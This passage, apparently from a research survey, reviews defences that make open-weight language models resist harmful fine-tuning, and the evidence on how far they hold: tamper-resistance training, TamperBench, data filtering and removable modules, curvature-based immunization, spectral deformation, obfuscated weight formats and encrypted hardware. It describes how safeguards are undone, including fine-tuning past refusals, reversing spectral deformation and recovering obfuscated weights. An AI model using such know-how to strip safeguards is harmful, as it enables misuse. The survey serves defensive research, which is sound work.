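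Representation noising lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, and a TAR model largely recovered its biosecurity score after fine-tuning on text that did not cover the restricted subject. Harmless examples can't teach a model dangerous material that they don't contain, so the information must still have been in the weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even removing the information would not prove that a model resists tampering.

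Qi and colleagues also criticized how the original TAR results were averaged. Twenty of the 28 modifications were variations of one method on the same data. Only two used a light form of fine-tuning that Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found effective against TAR, so it hardly affected the average. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more than the average. They recommend stating narrow limits and testing thoroughly within them, as with burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating effectively sets a tampering budget, since the safe has to withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes.

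### The defenders' replies

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and revised their paper. They found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a good deal of the restricted material, and they blamed this for the weakness to chat-style questions. They then cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the weakness was gone, but found that the new biosecurity model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions and performed notably worse on a wider range of tasks.

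The results varied because a software fault had overridden the random settings, so the tests used only orderings of the examples that had also appeared in training. With the fault corrected, Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same variation at 1,000 steps, but they report that TAR still consistently resists nearly all of their modifications for 500 steps. The figures in the table above come from the revised paper.

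The defence is still much stronger than its rivals in those tests, but 500 steps is a tenth of the original claim. Tamirisa and colleagues also say that people can eventually get around any tamper resistance, and that it should supplement other protections. Qi and colleagues agree that such methods may increase the effort an attack takes in some cases. The remaining dispute is mostly about how large and how reliable that increase is.

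### TamperBench

One reason for such disputes is that each team had chosen its own tests. Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026, after running the same tests on 21 models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with an added defence such as TAR. For these five, the team used the weights that the defences' developers had published.

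The benchmark includes nine tampering methods, of which two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one uses another approach. Software tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, for a total of 7,560 trials.

A separate AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on whether they complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing they were. Hossain and colleagues then took the most harmful result in which the model had lost no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the search picked a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent.

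All 21 models had a harm score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. All six kinds of harmful fine-tuning worked well, with average scores from 0.76 to 0.84. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so a high score does not always mean that tampering broke a strong safeguard.

The added defences made little difference. CRL, which trains a model to separate its representations of harmful and harmless text, gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average harm score from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR did best against deliberate tampering but had severe drawbacks.

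| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst harm score after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | About 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

About 8 percentage points of TAR's loss on MMLU-Pro came from answers in the wrong format, and the other 19 or so came from wrong answers. The total loss is much larger than the 10.6 points that Tamirisa and colleagues reported, probably in part because MMLU-Pro is a harder test. A developer would be unlikely to accept a model this weak in exchange for a harm score of 0.76.

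Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average harm score under deliberate tampering within 0.04 of the unprotected level on the two chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7 to 9 percent, about what guessing would give, and still allowed average harm scores of at least 0.70.

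The results were better against a weaker form of tampering, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. After the team tuned its settings, Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuning process lowered the score for a version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harm scores with the tuned defences were still at least 0.82. The defences may therefore help protect honest users whose data contains a few bad examples, but they would not stop someone who set out to remove the safeguards.

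TamperBench tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so it does not contradict TAR's results on dangerous knowledge. It did not test representation noising or SEAM, although it did test SDD, which, like SEAM, tries to make a model worse when someone fine-tunes it maliciously. Hossain and colleagues ran only a few trials on larger models, but found no sign that these resist tampering better. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights.

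### Rehearsing for one kind of modification

Glock seems to have shaped the new plate around the switch that criminals already used, and within days people claimed to have adapted the switch. TAR has the same weakness, because it trains against only the modifications in set *A*. During development, Tamirisa and colleagues found one kind of fine-tuning that defeated an early version and brought the biosecurity score to 58.7 percent. When they added it to *A*, the score dropped to 29.7 percent, and the average over all 26 modifications improved from 44.9 to 35.2.

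They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it also shows how much the protection depended on whether the developer had thought of a particular method. TAR did generalize to longer runs and some unseen data, which a metal plate cannot do. But a person who wants a new switch has to design and make one, whereas Hossain and colleagues got past the defences by using software to search through settings for known methods.

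The obvious response is to train against more kinds of modification. Casper and colleagues note that current methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps of determined fine-tuning, and suggest that a more diverse set of modifications might give protection that generalizes better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes a related approach by scaling up the attacks used in training. Wang and colleagues also point to Token Buncher, a 2026 method designed to resist harmful reinforcement learning, the type of training that OpenAI used to remove the refusals from gpt-oss. TAR and representation noising were designed to resist fine-tuning on examples, and defences aimed at fine-tuning may not hold against other kinds of change to a model.

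Rehearsing a broader range of attacks also takes more computation, since every cycle includes a simulated fine-tuning run on the full model. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight data-center processors for a model with 8 billion weights, and they expect computation to be a challenge for larger models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 350 times as many weights.

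## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

TAR did best at protecting against dangerous knowledge, but it suppresses knowledge the model has already learned. A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

Gun makers are less free to leave out the mechanism that makes conversion possible, because buyers of semi-automatics want a pistol that reloads itself. The closest match to leaving knowledge out of a model is the European alarm pistol, which its maker never builds to fire live ammunition. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, is more like deactivating a working gun.

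### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AISI, wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons but be otherwise normal. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark and the scientific papers that its makers had collected.

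Their filter first flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on the target subjects. This step flagged about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then scores each flagged document on whether it really covers the subject. Because the classifier processes only flagged documents, the whole pipeline added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

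The "strong" filter dropped every suspect document without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but used the classifier to keep harmless documents in the last 50 billion, which included extra scientific text. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their data.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking to a version of it. This safeguard is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes the dangerous subject. They left out TAR because they thought it took a lot of compute and was delicate.

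The team had to fix the benchmark before it could measure ignorance, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and took the answer it gave the highest probability as its choice. Guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

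| Score (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple-choice questions they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, though some of that may be skill at taking tests. Filtering barely changed their general ability. But even the unfiltered model was weak for its size, because the team stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on the original benchmark. A model with much more training might learn more from the documents that the filter missed.

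### Ten thousand steps of further training

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted every kind of tampering better than the others did, except direct manipulation of their internal activity, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions.

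Filtering also benefits honest users. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject. A hospital or software firm could therefore adapt a filtered model without accidentally teaching it what the developer had left out, provided its own data didn't cover the subject.

Ten thousand training steps are cheap to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the result as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that this training would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost.

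They expect data to be the main obstacle. The benchmark's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. If they are right, someone tampering with a filtered model would spend nearly all of their budget on data and skill. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be, so the $200,000 figure is a rough indication at best.

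### When the prompt contains the answer

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstract, none of the safeguards worked, alone or together.

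O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact in a single abstract. A model that could combine dozens of papers and explain them to a beginner would add much more, but these questions did not test that ability.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

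The model learns from any dangerous documents that the filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic and its fellows program, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect of those documents. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), lets the model learn the unwanted subject but steers that learning into a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release.

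Let *θ_forget* be the small set of weights and *θ_retain* all the others. Training treats each piece of text according to its label:

1. For text labeled as the unwanted subject, the model uses all its weights to predict the next token, but only *θ_forget* changes.
2. For text labeled as safe, the developer temporarily sets *θ_forget* to zero, so the other weights learn to work without it.
3. For text without a confident label, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.

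With *L* for the error and *η* for the step size, the rule for the unwanted subject is

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{forget}}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}$$

When training ends, the developer sets *θ_forget* to zero permanently.

The method's main advantage is how it handles unlabeled text. Once the model relies on *θ_forget* for a subject, an unlabeled document on that subject mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting *θ_forget* to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is equivalent to less than 1 percent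 of the unlabeled text leaking through. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They set aside between 1.6 and 3.1 percent of the components in each layer for biology. They compared it with a model trained without the biology articles and a more strictly filtered one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. The SGTM model was worse at biology than either, and it kept more knowledge of neighboring subjects than the strictly filtered model did, but it needed about 5 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

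*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. Its method, GRAM, gave separate modules to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The researchers tested versions of it on models with up to 5 billion weights, and deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run with four modules yields sixteen possible versions of the model. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, GRAM removed knowledge more thoroughly than filtering did. They have not worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

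With either method, a developer could let vetted researchers use the full model on the developer's own machines and publish only the reduced one. The two versions would resemble the M16 and its civilian counterpart, the AR-15, and might have the same weakness. If someone stole or leaked a deleted module, it would presumably fit the published weights, just as M16 parts fit the AR-15.

### How fast the knowledge comes back

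Shilov and colleagues also measured how much retraining each model needed to match an unfiltered model's error on biology. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal activity on the unwanted subject toward a random direction, needed 50 steps. The model with only biology articles filtered out needed 325, and the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model each needed 350. SGTM improved the balance between what the model lost and what it kept, but it was no harder to reverse than strict filtering.

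Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning slower than with filtering alone. They filtered out medical documents, then took one training step in the opposite direction on some of them after every 50 ordinary steps, which raised the model's error on the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related method, adding false biology to the training data, but it gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the real questions.

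| Tokens needed to relearn the subject | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million, on top of filtering |
| Filtering documents | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | – | 0.23 million |
| SGTM | 92 million | – |
| DETER | – | 2.09 million |

The two columns are not comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up the papers' style, before it learns much medicine. Within their column, DETER required 20 times as much retraining as filtering did. That is a big improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data.

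DETER also somewhat weakened the model's knowledge of biology, which Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. The model's error on biology questions rose by 0.59 compared with an unfiltered model, against 0.44 for filtering alone. Its error on medical questions rose far more, by 4.09, against 1.27 for filtering alone.

Other evidence on unlearning is also discouraging. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought a model treated with another unlearning method, MaxEnt, nearly back to the level of one trained on all the data, while filtering and GRAM held up well. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that on three models, the unlearning methods that looked best at first weakened the most after retraining. A developer who tests only the finished model, without retraining it, could easily choose the wrong method.

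### Filtering in released models

Biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and their developers already release versions trained on filtered data. The training data for Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins.

To test how well such filtering lasts, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99 percent as much. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost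 only $47 to $79 even for the largest model.

This estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is low for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need support from controls on access to the data or the models. They also stress that they measured predictions about viral proteins, and that nobody yet knows how scores on those predictions translate into an ability to cause harm.

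Developers of language models have published little about how they filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed sexual content and personal data before training, but left filters for individual harms to future versions. Moonshot's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data is unusually informative.

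### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of its training documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can be abusive without any special facts, so leaving out a small set of documents does not prevent it. Other teams had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers.

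The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed on some niche scientific topics, possibly because a model can work out much of a narrow topic from related material that the filter keeps.

Knowledge about particular viruses looks like a good candidate for removal. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out data on only some virus families, the models mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. The models apparently learned each family largely from its own data.

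Hacking ability is much harder to keep out of a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability even though Moonshot left out the hacking data, and Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defense as an unsolved problem for filtering. GRAM's cybersecurity module doesn't settle whether it can be done, because Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicts specialist text, and a model could get worse at that and still be able to break into a computer.

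*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides some experimental support for this distinction. The researchers varied the share of training steps that used SGTM, which changed how much the models' knowledge of biology was mixed with their other knowledge. The more mixed it was, the more unlearning damaged everything else. They did not test hacking, but it is probably heavily mixed with other knowledge, as are fraud and disinformation, which depend mostly on writing well.

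### What false positives cost science

In their broader test, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98 percent of the documents on the target subjects. But only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were about those subjects, so more than half of what the strong filter removed may have been harmless. The list includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", which all appear in ordinary medical research. A general test averages over dozens of subjects, so it could easily miss the loss of knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs. The classifier recovers some of the harmless documents, which may explain why the weakly filtered model scored better on the general tests.

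Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this drawback by filtering individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. They were partly inspired by GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A document filter can remove such a phrase only by discarding the whole page.

They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, treating medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. It also removed medical ability far more thoroughly. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.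 On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

Hardly anyone would want a general assistant that knows no medicine. Rathi and Radford chose such a broad subject because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. A real filter would target a narrower subject. Legitimate users would lose less, but the model might also reconstruct the missing knowledge more easily.

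A model that lacks knowledge of a subject also needs to decline questions about it, since otherwise it may invent an answer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The choice of filter therefore affects whether a developer can train the model to refuse only the intended questions.

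### Larger models and models that look things up

It is unclear whether filtering will remain effective as models improve. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models were better than smaller ones at the subject filtered out of their training data, even though the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Someone planning harm cares about what the model can do, not how it compares with an unfiltered version.

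The difficulty of relearning also depends on whether one measures data or computing. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the data needed to undo filtering fell from 130,000 tokens to 100,000 as the models grew about ninefold. Each token takes roughly nine times as much computing in the larger model, so the total computing still rose, as it did with the protein models. If good data is the main obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues expect, the falling token count is the more worrying figure.

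A strong enough model might also infer what the developer left out. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer general knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data, and consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge from filtered data. The filtered language models in these experiments were far too weak to test this. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a much better subject, but training a second version without a subject such as virology would be extremely expensive.

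Search is a more immediate problem. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model with 400 million weights that learned to use web search during pretraining. With search, it answered factual questions better on average than a 3-billion-weight model without search, although its pretraining used about 6,700 times less computing. The questions were harmless, but the result suggests a small model can make up for a great deal of missing knowledge by looking it up.

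A developer can't stop people from connecting a downloaded model to a search engine, but it can include search in its tests, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Filtered models need the same kind of test because fine-tuning combined with supplied information defeated every safeguard O'Brien and colleagues tried.

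## Model structures and file formats that obstruct modification

Data filtering and resistance training both change what a model learns. A developer could instead put the barrier in the model's structure or in the format of the released weights. The developer can rearrange the weights so that further training is slow, publish them in a disguised form that runs but hides the original numbers, or encrypt them so that they run only inside special hardware. Disguise and encryption began mainly as ways to protect a developer's property, which affects how well they suit safety.

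### Why training can be slow

Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. The steepest way down points straight at the bottom in a round bowl, but in a long, narrow valley it points mostly across the valley, so training bounces between the steep sides and makes slow progress along the floor.

The condition number, *κ*, measures how narrow the valley is. It is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the gentlest:

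$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

The simplest example has two weights and this error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max} w_1^2 + \sigma_{\min} w_2^2\right)$$

The bottom is where both weights are zero. A training step of size *η* multiplies *w₁* by 1 − *ησ*_max and *w₂* by 1 − *ησ*_min. If *η* is larger than 2/*σ*_max, *w₁* grows with every step and training falls apart, so the steep direction limits how fast the weights can move in the gentle one. The best fixed step size is 2/(*σ*_max + *σ*_min), and each step then multiplies the distance to the bottom by

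$$\frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1}$$

At *κ* = 10, this factor is about 0.82, and cutting the distance a thousandfold takes about 34 steps. At *κ* = 10,000, the factor is 0.9998, and the same reduction takes about 34,500 steps. A fine-tune that took a minute at *κ* = 10 would take nearly 17 hours at *κ* = 10,000.

However, *κ* depends on how the developer represents the weights. Anyone who knows the two curvatures in this example can rescale *w₁* to turn the valley into a round bowl, then reach the bottom in one step. A high *κ* therefore protects a model only if this rescaling is hard to find or requires a lot of computation to use. Rescaling is much harder with billions of weights than with two, but some training software already estimates the curvature during training.

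### Immunized models

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the condition number *κ* only for harmful training. They call a model immunized if *κ* is much higher for the harmful task and no higher for ordinary tasks than it would be without the model, and the model still does its original job well.

They worked with image models and froze the part that turns a picture into a list of features. The simulated user trained only a small classifier on top. In the simplest version, the curvature that this user faces is

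$$H = \theta^{\top} K \theta$$

where *K* records how much the user's data vary in each direction, and *θ* is the frozen part, which can stretch or shrink those directions. Suppose the ordinary data vary a hundred times as much in one direction as in another, while the harmful data vary equally in both. If *θ* shrinks the first direction a hundredfold, *κ* for the ordinary task falls from 10,000 to 1, and *κ* for the harmful task rises from 1 to 10,000.

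This works only when the harmful and ordinary training data vary most and least in different directions. Otherwise, whatever slows harmful training also slows ordinary training. That could be a serious obstacle in a language model, because dangerous biology and vaccine research share most of their vocabulary and ideas.

On pictures of handwritten digits, the method succeeded for all 90 pairs of ordinary and "harmful" tasks. The effect was smaller on two larger networks, ResNet18 and ViT, where recognizing car models stood in for the harmful task. *κ* rose 2.4-fold on ResNet18 and 7.9-fold on ViT, which by the textbook formula multiplies the number of steps by only about as much. ResNet18's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2 to 62.4 percent, while ViT's rose by one point. The theory also assumes that the user keeps the frozen part frozen, but someone with all the weights has no reason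 to.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high *κ* is not enough on its own. In the two-weight example, someone who starts directly up the steep side of the valley can reach the bottom in one well-chosen step. The paper's method, BECON, therefore also flattens the surface around the released weights, so that harmful training has little slope to follow.

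The first test simulated a customer who slips harmful examples into a fine-tuning run on the developer's own service. When these made up 20 percent of the data, an ordinary Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 23.9 percent of malicious prompts. Raising *κ* alone lowered this to 20.1 percent, flattening alone to 10.4 percent, and the two together to 3.7 percent.

BECON did less well against someone who has the weights and trains only on harmful data:

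| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | Representation noising | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

The figures are the share of malicious prompts that drew a harmful answer. By 100 passes, the three defenses perform almost equally badly. Making each training step five times larger, which takes no extra computation, raised BECON's harmful-answer rate after five passes from 1.0 to 34.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Their method also lowered the model's scores on two general tests by about four points.

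### Spectral deformation

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much stronger barrier of this type and proves that people can undo it. Rosati was also the first author of the representation noising paper.

The method, spectral deformation, works because very different weights can give identical outputs. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights, *a* and *b*. The output equals the input if both weights are 1, and also if *a* is 1,000 and *b* is 0.001. But in the second version, adding 0.001 to *b* doubles the output. For the usual squared error, the sharpest curvature is *a*² + *b*², which rises from 2 to about a million, so the largest stable training step is about 500,000 times smaller.

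Spectral deformation magnifies the strongest directions in each selected layer of a finished model, then adds another layer that cancels the effect. The resulting model is somewhat larger but gives the same answers, and its scores on general tests changed by no more than one point. The method needs no harmful examples and very little computing. Altering ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

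Rosati and colleagues compared spectral deformation with ten earlier defenses that try to keep a model from relearning biosecurity knowledge. With each earlier defense, the model's quiz score climbed back above 60 percent in at least one training setting, often in fewer than 100 steps. Even the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model passed 60 percent in about 126 steps. Its developers had reported resistance for 10,000 steps, but they used a version of the quiz that was harder to guess, so the two results are not directly comparable. With spectral deformation at a magnification of 10,000, training wrecked Llama-3.1-8B within about ten steps at every setting tested, and its quiz score stayed at or below the level of guessing.

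Too little magnification can make harmful fine-tuning easier. In a separate test, an unprotected model needed 293 steps to reach the target at the gentlest setting. With a magnification of 1,000, it needed only about 33, though at least one run also damaged the model. The runs did not all collapse until the magnification reached a million.

The weakness is that anyone who understands the rearrangement can reverse it by making the model bigger. If the developer has magnified a layer to strength *M*, a model about *k* times as large can bring that strength down to

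$$M^{1/k}$$

If *M* is a million, tripling the size reduces it to 100. The developer can raise *M* a hundredfold without penalty, but this adds only a fixed amount to the size the other side needs. Rosati and colleagues tested this on a model with 360 million weights after rearranging all its layers. Undoing a magnification of 100,000 required about four times as many weights, and undoing one of ten million about ten times as many. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

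They also proved, under fairly standard assumptions, that any method that can raise the curvature without limit while leaving the answers unchanged has to work through the weight matrices, and so has the same weakness. The extra size might still matter for the largest models. Quadrupling Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes would bring it to more than 22 terabytes, and few people have the hardware to train a model that big. But no one has tried the method or its reversal at that scale.

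Rosati and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the method, to stop people from accidentally weakening a model's refusals. The method would do that, but only because it blocks all fine-tuning, harmless or harmful. They hope later versions can target particular kinds of data.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (May 2026) describes a method that also slows training in every subject but leaves it possible. In tests on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion weights, the locked models learned more slowly than ordinary ones and never quite matched their best results. The remaining gap was small, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability about 2 to 5 percent lower. That would hardly hinder someone who wants harmful answers, and the researchers did not measure whether the locked models resist becoming harmful.

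### Formats that run but hide the weights

A developer can also publish something that produces the model's answers without containing its weights in readable form. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024; not the team behind SEAM) proposed such a format, called TaylorMLP. They wanted to let people try a model on private data without sending that data to the developer, and then request the real weights under a contract.

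The format uses the Taylor series, a standard way to approximate a curve *g* near a point *z₀*:

$$g(z) \approx \sum_{n=0}^{N} \frac{g^{(n)}(z_0)}{n!}\,(z - z_0)^n$$

Here *g*⁽ⁿ⁾ is the curve's *n*th derivative, and more terms give a closer match. Each layer of a language model applies a fixed curve of this type to its numbers and multiplies the results by weights. A developer using TaylorMLP merges some of those weights with the series coefficients and publishes only the merged numbers. In Llama-3-8B, this method hid 1.3 billion of the 8 billion weights.

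The disguised models kept their accuracy but were much slower because they had to calculate every term. Llama-3-8B took 4.3 times as long to produce each token, Mistral-7B 8.7 times and Phi-2 nearly four times. Wang and colleagues present the delay as a benefit, since a model that slow is good enough for a trial but not for a large business.

They also said that nobody could reconstruct the weights and that the usual lightweight fine-tuning would not work without them. To test the first claim, they replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to relearn them from data. This failed, and Mistral-7B's average score fell from 46 to 8 percent. But the test did not use the published numbers, which are the most useful evidence available to a real user.

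In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) used those numbers to recover between 99.76 and 100 percent of the hidden weights to within 1 percent of their true values. Recovering the weights of Llama-2-13B, the largest model they tried, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, at an estimated cost of $0.22. In New York's terms, TaylorMLP was comparable to a pistol notch that anyone could remove with household tools.

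Yang and colleagues blame the lack of a precise security claim, and offer three possible definitions. A format could guarantee that nobody can recover the original weights, that nobody can get the same answers with less computing than the format requires, or that nobody can tell which of two original models a published file came from. They show that a format that lets someone recover the original weights also fails the other two tests. For instance, someone who has the original weights can run them at full speed. They recommend that developers prove a format secure by linking it to a mathematical problem that experts already consider hard, and have people try to break it before release, because a developer who discovers a flaw later cannot recall the files.

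None of the three definitions covers fine-tuning, so a format could meet them all and still let people remove a model's refusals. TaylorMLP left most of Llama's weights exposed, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether training only those weights would be enough to remove the refusals.

Phones and laptops may have a small secure area that the owner cannot read, but it is too slow to run a whole language model. Designers therefore keep the sensitive parts of a model there and send disguised weights to the ordinary graphics processor. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists many such schemes, which shuffle the weights, rescale them or add masks, and criticizes them for combining these tricks without a systematic basis. ArrowCloak, one of the more elaborate schemes, added a mask to counter an attack called ArrowMatch, but *Hiding Directions,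 Leaking Structure* (2026) then described an attack that broke ArrowCloak too.

### Encrypted weights in secure hardware

Newer data-center processors avoid this compromise by running the whole model inside a protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the area's memory with keys that the host computer's operating system never has. The protection covers the main processor, the graphics processors and the connections between them. The developer can then send a model to a customer's own building, in roughly the way that NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes:

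1. The developer encrypts the weights and supplies them with the software that will run them.
2. The customer starts that software on an approved machine.
3. The hardware measures what has loaded and signs a report, which anyone can trace back to the manufacturer. This is called attestation.
4. A key-release service checks the report. If the hardware and software are what the developer approved, the service sends the decryption key into the protected area.

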